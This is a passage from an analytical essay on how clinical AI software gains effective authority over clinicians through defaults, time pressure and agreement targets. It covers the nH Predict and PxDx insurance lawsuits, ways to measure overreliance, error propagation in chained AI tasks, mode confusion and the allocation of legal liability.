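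The drafts may also not save enough time for a careful check. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians saved about 20 seconds per reply in the New York study. But the software drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of messages received no reply. That makes four unnecessary drafts for every message answered, and glancing at each for five seconds would use up the 20 seconds saved. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. When it does, a physician can save time only by editing the draft less than it needs.

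Defaults can also create a false record of review. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft reply about a patient's knee and elbow. The draft ends by stating that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named person. The software wrote this statement before anyone had reviewed the draft. The physician in this example rewrote the reply in 59 words, but a physician who sent the draft unread would have sent the same statement.

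### The effort of disagreeing

To overrule software, a clinician has to find out that it is wrong and then act. Both steps take effort, and designers control much of that effort.

People defer more to AI as its outputs become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Explanations, the usual remedy, often don't help and can make people accept more wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

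A clinical screen should make the software's recommendations easy to check. If the software recommends against penicillin and shows the line in the record that mentions a rash, the doctor can check the claim in seconds. If it gives three paragraphs of plausible reasoning, the doctor has to check those too.

Clinicians may accept an AI recommendation even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. It contrasts this result with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied mostly on themselves, so not all clinicians defer to AI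 in this way.

The effort of recording a disagreement is easier to change. Suppose that accepting a suggestion takes one click, while rejecting it requires a menu, a typed reason and about 45 seconds. A nurse who rejects 10 of 60 suggestions in a shift spends seven and a half minutes recording those rejections, while a colleague who accepts all 60 finishes sooner and leaves a tidier record.

### Time per case

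Time limits have an effect that a hospital can calculate before it buys anything. If a proper check takes *t* minutes, the software produces *N* outputs a day and staff have *T* minutes for checking, the largest share they can check properly is

T / (N × t).

Suppose a doctor has one hour to check 120 outputs, and each check takes two minutes. The doctor can check 30 of them, or 25%. The other 90 take effect on the software's authority, regardless of who signs them. If the doctor instead spreads the hour evenly, each output gets 30 seconds, which is too short for a proper check. Physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, with only a written summary to read.

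The formula gives an upper limit. Staff who have enough time may still not use it to check.

### Targets for agreement

The most serious allegations about workflow pressure come from American health insurance. They concern whether an insurer pays for care, not which treatment a doctor chooses, but a patient who can't pay for the care may lose it.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built a program called nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026), Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

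For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the prediction. If it applied to an average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Either way, staff would have had to treat the prediction largely as a decision, even though it was officially advice.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide for providers and families about the help a patient may need. The spokesperson said it is not used for coverage decisions, which depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

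The dispute is now in federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and seek to represent other patients too.

Federal law blocked several of the claims, but those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived. The surviving claims depend on the gap between declared and effective authority. The insurer's documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, but the plaintiffs allege that it used AI instead.

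In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to supplant physicians' decisions. The company must also produce performance evaluation, pay and discipline records for the staff who make recommendations about this kind of care. It does not have to hand over the source code. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage.

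That question may take a long time to reach trial. In its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and said it expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates could slip, because on 1 September the court let the company amend its answer to the complaint, gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

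The March order in the case cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The tool may have caused that rise, but people applying a stricter policy could also have caused it.

The complaint also alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed, and many people quote this as the tool's error rate. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be assumed to apply to the other 99,800 denials. But the small number of appeals doesn't show that those denials were right.

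Potter describes a lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx system. The complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second, and Cigna is contesting the case. A doctor formally made each decision by signing the denial, but one second is too short to open and read a patient's record. If the allegation is accurate, the pace left the doctors with no effective authority over individual claims, and the system's output was the decision.

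In the nH Predict allegations, staff could review a case but were penalized for disagreeing with the software. A hospital could create the same situation by ranking its radiologists on how often they agree with the software. In the PxDx allegations, doctors had no time to review cases, which could also happen in a hospital that adds software outputs without adding staff.

### Measuring effective authority

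A hospital can measure how much authority software has by checking what staff do when it is wrong. The two basic figures are the share of correct outputs that staff accept and the share of wrong ones. The gap between them shows how well staff tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

In the table, two hypothetical teams use the same software, which is labeled as augmentation and is wrong 5% of the time. The last row uses the earlier formula for errors after review, and assumes that staff correct any wrong output they reject and introduce an error when they reject a correct one.

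| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Gap | 7 points | 67 points |
| Error rate after review | 7.35% | 4.35% |

Team A treats correct and wrong outputs almost alike, so its effective mode is close to automation, whatever the mode is called. On these assumptions, its review does more harm than good because it rejects more correct outputs than wrong ones. The software would have to be wrong about 23% of the time before Team A's review reduced errors, whereas Team B's review helps once the software is wrong a little over 4% of the time.

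Many hospitals would look at the override rate instead, because computers log it automatically. But a hospital can't use it to distinguish these teams without also knowing how often the software is wrong. Team A overrides 3% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, or just over 3.3% of all outputs. Team B overrides 70% of wrong outputs, but if it used a better version of the software that was wrong only 0.5% of the time, its override rate would also be just over 3.3%.

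A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Staff who reject 30% of correct recommendations and 30% of incorrect ones look independent in the log, but the gap between the two rates is zero.

The rate at which clinicians accept wrong outputs also needs a baseline, because they may make the same mistake without any software, as the radiologists in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues often did. The AI's influence is only the increase above that baseline. In the sepsis experiment, the single recommendation raised the share of physicians' decisions that matched it by about 19 percentage points.

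Sivaraman and colleagues also object to recording advice only as "followed" or "not followed", because a physician who takes half of a recommendation counts as having rejected it. For a quantity such as a dose, a hospital can measure partial influence by asking for a judgement before and after the advice:

influence = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

The AI's influence is how far a doctor moves from their first answer toward the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a doctor first chooses 20 mg, sees the AI suggest 40 mg and settles on 30 mg, the influence is 0.5. A value of 0 means the doctor kept the first answer, and 1 means the doctor adopted the AI's. But asking for a first answer changes the workflow, so a team might reason carefully during the measurement and stop when first answers are no longer required.

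Review time can rule out a real review but can't confirm one. One second is too short, but a record may stay open for ten minutes because the doctor has stepped away.

Researchers can also look for software's influence in physicians' written notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which some physicians had help from a chatbot. The researchers tried to classify the physicians' notes by whether the chatbot had been involved, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that physicians didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it can't rule out influence that improved some decisions and worsened others, because such effects could cancel out across the notes.

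### Remedies and their costs

The most popular remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists, cites an experiment in which radiologists either saw an X-ray together with the AI's reading or first recorded a provisional diagnosis. Those who committed first were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less helpful. Lower agreement is an improvement only when the AI is wrong, and the trials of reading order described earlier haven't settled which order gives better diagnoses.

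Cognitive forcing adds steps that interrupt people's automatic acceptance of AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two kinds of simple explanation and with no AI, in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than the explanations did. It helped people more if they scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking.

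Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment on predicting violence among psychiatric patients, with 373 participants, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly for people with a low need for cognition, so they seem weakest for the people least inclined to check the recommendations on their own.

Having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's output also takes time. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, and at that rate 40 independent judgements take about 70 minutes. If the hospital bought the software to save that time, this step removes the benefit. It makes more sense for decisions where a mistake would be serious, or for a random sample of cases, than for every output.

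Staff may also resent having to enter a provisional diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduce overreliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. A doctor who resents this step can type the first thing that comes to mind, and the log then shows an independent judgement that the doctor never made.

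Forced justification has a similar weakness. Software that requires a reason only when a clinician disagrees makes agreement easier and so increases its own authority. A fairer design would also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances, though people could still paste in the same sentence every time. Pan and colleagues want the form to require details of the particular case, so that "agree with AI" is not enough. They would reserve compulsory pauses for high-risk decisions and have hospitals track how often staff bypass a safeguard and how burdensome they find it. Like the rest of their scheme, these proposals are untested.

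*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warning participants about the AI's errors reduced how much of its bias they adopted. The task was fictitious so that prior knowledge couldn't interfere, but this means the result may not carry over to doctors who have used the same software every day for a year. The Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians showed that people can still follow AI's mistakes after learning about its faults at length.

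Seeded errors are mistakes that a hospital plants among real outputs to see whether staff catch them. They measure the share of wrong outputs that staff accept, the one figure that ordinary logs can't provide. Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish a team like A from one like B. If a team accepts 18 of the 20, its true rate is probably between 68% and 99%. If it accepts 6, the range is about 12% to 54%, which doesn't overlap with the first. But 20 errors are far too few to show whether a new screen has cut the rate from 35% to 30%.

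An error planted to test staff must never reach a patient. The system has to intercept it as soon as someone accepts it, and if it can't do that reliably, the hospital should run the test on old cases in a separate session. Staff would then know they were being tested and would probably look harder than usual. They would probably also look harder if planted errors were too common. If one in every 100 outputs contains a planted error, a team has to review 2,000 outputs to see 20.

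The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the software really makes. Most doctors would notice a tenfold overdose, but an allergy missing from a fluent summary is much harder to spot. A hospital that planted only overdoses would overestimate how well its staff catch the software's errors.

Finally, managers have to avoid making the results another target. If a hospital disciplines people for accepting planted errors, their safest response is to reject anything doubtful, so they also accept fewer correct outputs. The hospital should therefore always report the acceptance rates for planted errors and correct outputs together, preferably for teams instead of individuals.

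Some teams will still accept nearly everything the software suggests, even after a hospital has changed the wording, removed the defaults and allowed more time. The hospital should then stop calling the task augmentation. It can either ask for the evidence that automation requires, including proof that the software is safe without a reviewer, or give the task back to people.

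## What happens when tasks in different modes are chained

Software has often done several steps alone before a clinician sees a recommendation, so the team reviewing it may no longer be able to see an error in one of those steps.

### The heart monitor, step by step

Safavi-Naini and colleagues count at least seven separate competency claims in the heart patch. Signal software reduces the recorded trace to structured features in automation mode, and a separate program uses them to rate urgency in augmentation mode. The clinician receives that rating with a summary, while the system asks the patient about recent symptoms and missed medication. The system calls an ambulance only after the clinician confirms.

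A hand-off is the point where one task's output becomes the input of another task, agent or person. Safavi-Naini and colleagues point out two, one between the signal software and the urgency classifier and one where the chain branches towards the patient and the ambulance service, but following every output to its next user gives at least five. They write that each branch has its own accountability structure but do not name the people in it, so the last two columns here are only a plausible allocation.

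| Hand-off | What passes | Who answers for sending it | Who answers for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder to signal software | The raw trace | The patch's maker | The signal software's maker |
| Signal software to urgency classifier | Structured features | The signal software's maker | The classifier's maker |
| Classifier to clinician | An urgency category and a summary | The classifier's maker, and the clinic that set up the alerts | The clinician |
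| Patient to clinician | Answers about symptoms and medication | The maker, for asking the right questions | The clinician |
| Clinician to ambulance service | A confirmation and clinical details | The clinician for the decision, the maker for its delivery | The ambulance service |

The patient questions are hard to label because the same step can be augmentation for one person and automation for another. Safavi-Naini and colleagues call them augmentation, which fits the patient, who still does the thinking. For the clinician, the step is automation, because software took the history alone, as with the restricted version of AMIE.

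A hand-off can also fail when the tasks on both sides of it work. Philips sells a heart-monitoring service in which software analyses ECG events and a cardiology technician reviews them before reporting to the clinician. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, some events that arrived between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician. They included dangerous rhythms that the algorithm had correctly flagged, and some of the events met the criteria for alerting the clinician. The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem.

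The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) lists 41,282 customers. It traces the failure to an analysis step that was switched off, and gives the cause as "use error". A person nominally reviewed the events, but a software setting had in effect determined that nobody would review the lost ones. The correction also has a weak hand-off, because Philips puts newly found emergencies in a summary report on a website instead of alerting practices in the usual way, and leaves it to clinicians to tell their patients.

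### Why the modes do not add up

Suppose software summarises a patient's record and then recommends a treatment based on the summary. The summary is automated, but the recommendation is augmented, so a clinician reviews it before anyone acts. The record includes a bleeding ulcer from last year, but the summary leaves it out, and the software recommends a blood thinner. The clinician checks the recommendation against the summary and the guideline, correctly finds that it follows from both, and agrees to a drug that may make the patient bleed.

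Some illustrative numbers show how much this can matter. Say the summary omits a decisive fact, meaning one that would change the right decision, in 4% of cases, and the clinician notices a tenth of these omissions. The recommendation is wrong for other reasons in 5% of cases, and the clinician catches 60% of those errors. The errors that get through are

omissions: 4% × 0.9 = 3.6%

wrong recommendations: 5% × 0.4 = 2%

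A case turns out right only if it avoids both. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of cases that go wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.036)(1 − 0.02) ≈ 5.5%.

A hospital that measured only the reviewed step would report 2%. Changing how much the clinician catches gives these results:

| What the clinician catches | Omissions that get through | Wrong recommendations that get through | Cases that go wrong |
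|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no review) | 4.0% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 10% of omissions, 60% of wrong recommendations | 3.6% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 10% of omissions, every wrong recommendation | 3.6% | 0% | 3.6% |
| 60% of both | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| A third of both | 2.7% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| 90% of omissions, 60% of wrong recommendations | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Omissions account for less than half of the errors before review but nearly two-thirds of those that remain afterward, because the clinician mostly removes the errors that are visible in the recommendation. Even perfect review of the recommendation would leave 3.6% of cases wrong. The hospital could reach the same error rate by giving clinicians enough time with the record to catch 60% of the omissions.

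Well over 2% of cases would go wrong even if the two kinds of error were not independent. The figure would be 5.6% if they never fell on the same patient and 3.6% if they overlapped as much as possible.

Smaller omissions could add to the total by making the recommendation worse, even if they don't decide it. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a study of AI reviewers outside medicine, found a similar effect in one pipeline, where the error rate at a later step was 31% when the earlier output was clean and 47% when it was imperfect. But imperfect inputs accounted for only about 16% of the later errors, because most inputs were clean. Whether the share would be as small in a hospital depends on how often summaries leave things out.

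### How often summaries leave things out

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. The physicians reported 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations (statements that the record does not support). One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the summarised notes. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could take in only a few notes at a time, so current tools may well do better.

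A newer model still left out a lot. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and used their own software to search for omissions. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each stay. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed as clinically meaningful by at least one clinician.

Few omissions are decisive, though. According to Kahl and colleagues, 47% of the summaries in a study of 100 emergency visits lacked clinically relevant information, but that study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, rated the average error as having low potential for harm. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted visit notes that comes closest to giving a rate of decisive errors. Omissions affected 18% of cases, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious or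 imminent harm if nobody corrected it. The 5.3% isn't limited to omissions, but it makes the invented 4% look reasonable. The better-known figure of 3.45%, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites from a study by Asgari and colleagues, is even closer to 4%, but it can't be used as a share of patients because it comes from counting sentences.

Clinicians also leave things out of summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI's summary to the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI had not omitted important information. A doctor who relies on a colleague's summary can miss omitted information in much the same way as one who relies on software. A fair evaluation would therefore compare an automated summary with what clinicians find when they search the record themselves in the time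 available.

The other invented figure, that clinicians notice only a tenth of omissions, is less secure. Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, which is plausible because nothing on the page prompts a question. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment with drafted replies caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. If clinicians caught a third of both kinds, 5.9% of cases would go wrong, and the unreviewed summary would no longer be the main source of error. A fact missing from a long hospital record is probably harder to notice than one missing from a short draft, so the rate needs measuring on the actual task.

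### Cascading or correctable

The catch rate also explains an apparent contradiction in the Skill-Mix paper. Safavi-Naini and colleagues warn, when describing the anchoring layers, that errors in gathering and processing data "cascade forward" into all later reasoning. But when they discuss chains of agents, they show little concern about software that fetches laboratory values and notes, because its errors "remain correctable downstream".

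Someone later in a chain of tasks can correct an early error if they have another source of information and a reason to consult it. If the software fetches a potassium result so high that the patient should be in cardiac arrest, a doctor who sees the patient sitting up and talking will repeat the test. But if it fails to fetch a note about the patient's ulcer, the doctor sees nothing that conflicts with the recommendation.

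In the example, catching 90% of omissions would reduce the total to 2.4%, close to the figure for the reviewed step alone. If only 10% were caught, most omissions would carry through to later steps. The paper offers no way to tell which situation a hospital is in, and its reassurance could lead a hospital to apply the least scrutiny to the step that every other step depends on.

### The most-restrictive-cell rule

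Safavi-Naini and colleagues write that authority "does not compose predictably" when agents work in a chain. They worry that a clinician may carefully review what one agent has gathered without knowing that the next agent forms the hypothesis under automation. As a guardrail, they propose that a chain should not present its outputs at a higher level of authority than its most restrictive cell, unless explicit governance covers the whole chain's behaviour.

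In the blood-thinner example, the most restrictive cell is the recommendation, which is under augmentation, so the rule stops the software from ordering the drug by itself. Review reduces the share of cases that go wrong from 8.8% to 5.5%. Even with the rule in place, the 5.5% rate is almost three times the error rate of the reviewed step alone, because the rule only limits what the software may do with its recommendation, and the summary had already left out the ulcer.

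The rule is also awkward for monitoring, because software in that mode may not influence the current decision at all. Applied literally, the rule would bar a whole chain from advising on today's patient if one program in it only audits doctors' past readings. Safavi-Naini and colleagues include monitoring among the modes of their own example, the heart patch, so the patch would need the exception for explicit governance just to send an alert.

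They don't spell out what that governance would involve. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, a theoretical paper on accountability in systems of agents, suggest part of an answer. They observe that rules such as when to escalate a case can end up in an agent's written instructions, with no owner, version history or test record, and they call the resulting burden "rule debt". For the heart patch, someone would have to own the rule that separates routine alerts from urgent ones, and retest it whenever the program on either side of it changed.

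A hospital could supplement the guardrail by treating human review as a safeguard only against errors the reviewer could detect from what is on the screen. It would then test the whole chain, for example by deleting decisive facts from the summaries of old cases and recording how many final decisions were wrong. The FDA's discussion paper similarly proposes testing whether agents miss another program's errors.

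### Errors in chains of AI agents

Recent studies of AI agents show that an early error can go several steps without a visible symptom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of general-purpose agents and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first symptom. In part of the data, the median was 5 steps for invented facts and 8.5 for misread observations, although there were only ten misread observations. In one system, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it.

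*ClinLens* (2026) tested agents on analyses of hospital data and checked each stage of their work in order. Of 1,010 submissions, 89% selected the right patients, but only 5.8% also selected the right episodes of care. Typical mistakes included linking a scan to the wrong event. The study also found 111 submissions that reached the correct answer through an invalid workflow. A reviewer who checked only answers would have passed all of them, even though the same method could fail on the next patient.

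Adding agents can also reduce errors if some of them check the others. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, omissions fell from 38.5% of outputs with a single model to 24.5% with a group of agents, and hallucinations fell from 33.6% to 20.6%. *Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) planted an early error in each of 30 cases and reports that agents working together passed fewer of these errors on to treatment decisions. But a language model wrote those cases, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

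Checking seems to reduce missing information less than it reduces unsupported claims, in at least some settings. In mental health screening, *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (2026) compared a single model with a group that included an auditing agent. With the group, unsupported claims of severity fell by about 65%, from 33.2% to 11.7%, while missing symptom context fell by about a third, from 18.4% to 12.1%.

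Fox and colleagues tested this directly and found a similar gap. They made 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note was sound and the other had a single error, and asked AI judges to score both. Across eight judge designs, the judges rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question barely helped. Having the judge list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped more.

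The most sensitive version of that method caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. If it did equally well on the summaries in the blood-thinner example, and someone restored the missing fact after every correct flag, the share of cases that go wrong would fall from 5.5% to about 4.2%. But in every 1,000 cases, it would raise about 15 correct flags and 60 false ones. Clinicians might soon stop reading the flags if four in five were false.

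Lin and colleagues instead train their software on what clinicians included in past summaries. The software costs at most 13 cents a summary, but it would also learn clinicians' habits, so a fact they routinely leave out may not count as missing.

A summary can also make checking easier. In a pilot study, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* built heart failure summaries around a fixed set of items and linked the details to their sources. Physicians often reviewed charts faster with these summaries and were no less accurate. The links help physicians catch wrong statements, since no link can point to a fact that isn't in the record. The fixed list is probably more useful against omissions, because an empty space beside "history of bleeding" prompts the physician to check the chart.

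Agreement between agents is weak reassurance when they share the same inputs. Five agents that read the summary that omitted the ulcer would probably all recommend the blood thinner. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) looks for failures such as agents repeating their initial views and leaving conflicts unresolved.

### Losing track of the mode

Assigning authority by task also gives people more to keep track of. Aviation researchers encountered this problem when airliners gained flight computers with many modes. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) defines mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what automated systems do. Mode confusion is the loss of that ability.

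They give the 1990 crash at Bangalore as an example. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Without the pilot realising it, this switched the aircraft into a descent mode that left the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission. During an aborted takeoff, 65% did not know that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust. Only four pilots handled the automation completely correctly, and one of them was following the standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing.

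In a later report, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) conclude that such surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. They report similar patterns among physicians who use computer systems in critical care.

The heart patch could meet all three conditions. It sends routine alerts automatically but calls an ambulance only after confirmation. A night doctor who has seen alerts go out automatically all week might assume that an ambulance is also on its way when the software is still waiting for confirmation.

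This is a serious objection to mixed modes, but giving the whole product a single mode would not resolve it. The patch would still record and process the signal on its own, and calling the product "augmentation" would only make those steps harder to notice. The cockpit problems also came largely from modes that changed during the flight and from controls whose effect depended on the current mode. An urgency rating that is always advice does not change mode during use.

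Some of the safeguards described earlier change with the patient's condition or the site. Pan and colleagues would move a task to a stricter tier when a patient becomes unstable, and Vara's software can clear mammograms at different thresholds at different sites. Each adjustment makes sense alone, but a radiologist who works at two sites has to remember which arrangement applies at each. A hospital should probably accept slightly less precise assignments of authority so that modes rarely change.

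When the mode has to change, the screen should make the change obvious. Sarter and Woods recommend fewer and simpler modes, training in realistic situations, and displays that show what the automation is doing and what it will do next. They doubt that every team member should have to approve every input, because that would bring back the work automation was meant to save. For the patch, a message such as "Ambulance not called: waiting for you to confirm" would be enough to correct the night doctor's mistake.

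The absence of an alert also needs checking, since it can mean either a normal rhythm or a lost message. A daily count of events detected, reviewed and passed on would help distinguish the two. In the Philips case, comparing the number of events that needed review with the number technicians had seen might have revealed the fault in days instead of two years.

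## Who answers for an error in each mode

The heart events that Philips's service lost never reached a technician, so no technician misjudged them. Even so, someone may have to answer for the injuries. Accountability in medicine takes four forms, which fall on different people and depend on different proof:

| Kind | Who answers | What the other side has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
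| Professional duty | A licensed clinician | Conduct below the profession's standards, even if nobody was hurt | A reprimand, or limits on the licence |
| Malpractice liability | The clinician | Care below what a competent clinician would give, which caused an injury | Compensation |
| Product liability | The maker | A defect that caused an injury | Compensation |
| Institutional responsibility | The hospital or clinic | An employee's negligence, or the institution's own failure to test, staff or maintain something | Compensation |

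Software cannot owe a professional duty because it has no licence to lose. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announces a policy that AI cannot hold a licence. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to an AMA section, mentions two proposals that move in the opposite direction. One is a bill in Congress on letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs, and the other is a Texas policy group's model law for autonomous AI providers.

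A wrong output does not by itself prove negligence or a defect. Software that detects 95% of cases of a disease misses one in 20 even when it works as described. If no competent clinician would have caught the miss, the patient may have no good claim against anyone. This gap in liability is widest under automation, where no clinician considers the case.

American courts have decided few cases about AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools* (Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, 2024) draws its lessons from 51 cases about injuries involving software of all kinds. Courts also disagree about whether software alone counts as a product.

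### Responsibility by mode

| Mode | Who made the decision | Who could have prevented the error | Who is likely to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The clinician | The clinician, or a hospital that already had a warning | The clinician, and the hospital if it ignored the warning |
| Augmentation | The clinician, with the AI's advice | The clinician if the error was detectable, the maker, and the hospital through time and training | The clinician first, often with the hospital, and the maker if the product was defective |
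| Automation | The software, under an arrangement that people approved beforehand | The maker, and the hospital that set the software up and audits it | The maker and the hospital, though the law is unsettled |

Under monitoring, the software has no part in the current decision, so the lack of a warning is a poor defence for a doctor who got that decision wrong. However, the software's warnings can make the hospital responsible. Suppose the software reports in March that a doctor keeps misreading a dangerous heart rhythm, and the hospital does nothing until September. Patients whose traces the doctor misread in between could argue that the hospital was negligent. They may struggle to prove it, because many American states keep hospitals' internal quality reviews out of malpractice trials.

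Under augmentation, the clinician is the obvious defendant. In the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, the Italian doctors and medico-legal specialists Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) write that in most legal systems, clinicians who use AI still have a duty to exercise independent judgement. A court would ask what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the same information and resources. A clinician could be negligent for adopting a poorly validated tool, or for unreasonably failing to use a good one once guidelines recommend it.

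How much checking is reasonable depends on the task. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a two-minute check costs $6 of a doctor's time and catches 60% of wrong outputs, and an uncaught error does $200,000 of harm. If the software is dangerously wrong once in 2,000 cases, the check prevents $60 of expected harm, so skipping it looks careless. Skipping it looks reasonable if the error rate is one in 50,000, because the check then prevents only $2.40 of expected harm. Malpractice courts rely more on what competent doctors do than on this formula, but the formula shows why one standard of checking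 will not suit every task in a product.

Under automation, attention shifts to the responsibility of the maker and the hospital. Santangelo and colleagues expect the maker's responsibility to be more prominent when a system departs from its specifications or fails despite proper use, and the hospital's to be central when it has provided too little local validation, training, staffing or monitoring.

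The Utah prescription pilot shows how the likely defendants can change while the software stays the same. In the first phase, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so a patient harmed by a bad renewal can blame the physician who approved it. In the next phase, the physician reviews renewals only afterwards, and a patient harmed by the same error would have a much weaker claim against that physician.

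### Four positions on who should answer

The most traditional position is that physicians remain responsible for every output they act on. Patients then know whom to hold responsible, and physicians have a reason to refuse bad advice. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American licensing bodies, took roughly this view in 2024, when it advised that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

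This position assumes that the physician can judge the advice. Under AMA policy, which Tyroch's resolution reprints, a "qualified human" should generally be able to override AI in medical decisions. The policy defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. By that definition, nobody is qualified to oversee software that predicts heart failure from ECGs that look normal to cardiologists.

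A second position is that **makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its performance**. Under AMA policy, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. For autonomous screening, diagnosis and treatment, the policy identifies this as the developer, who "must accept this liability" through measures such as insurance and agreements with users. Another party takes on the liability if it requires the use of AI in a way that prevents others from reducing the risk, or if it imposes a gag clause, a contract term that stops users from disclosing faults. Physicians should not be liable for a technology's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about it.

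Some makers already take responsibility for their software's diagnoses. Digital Diagnostics, the eye-screening company Michael Abràmoff founded, has said that it does and that it carries malpractice insurance. Abràmoff limits this responsibility to proper use, so a clinic that screens patients outside the approved group could still be liable for the result.

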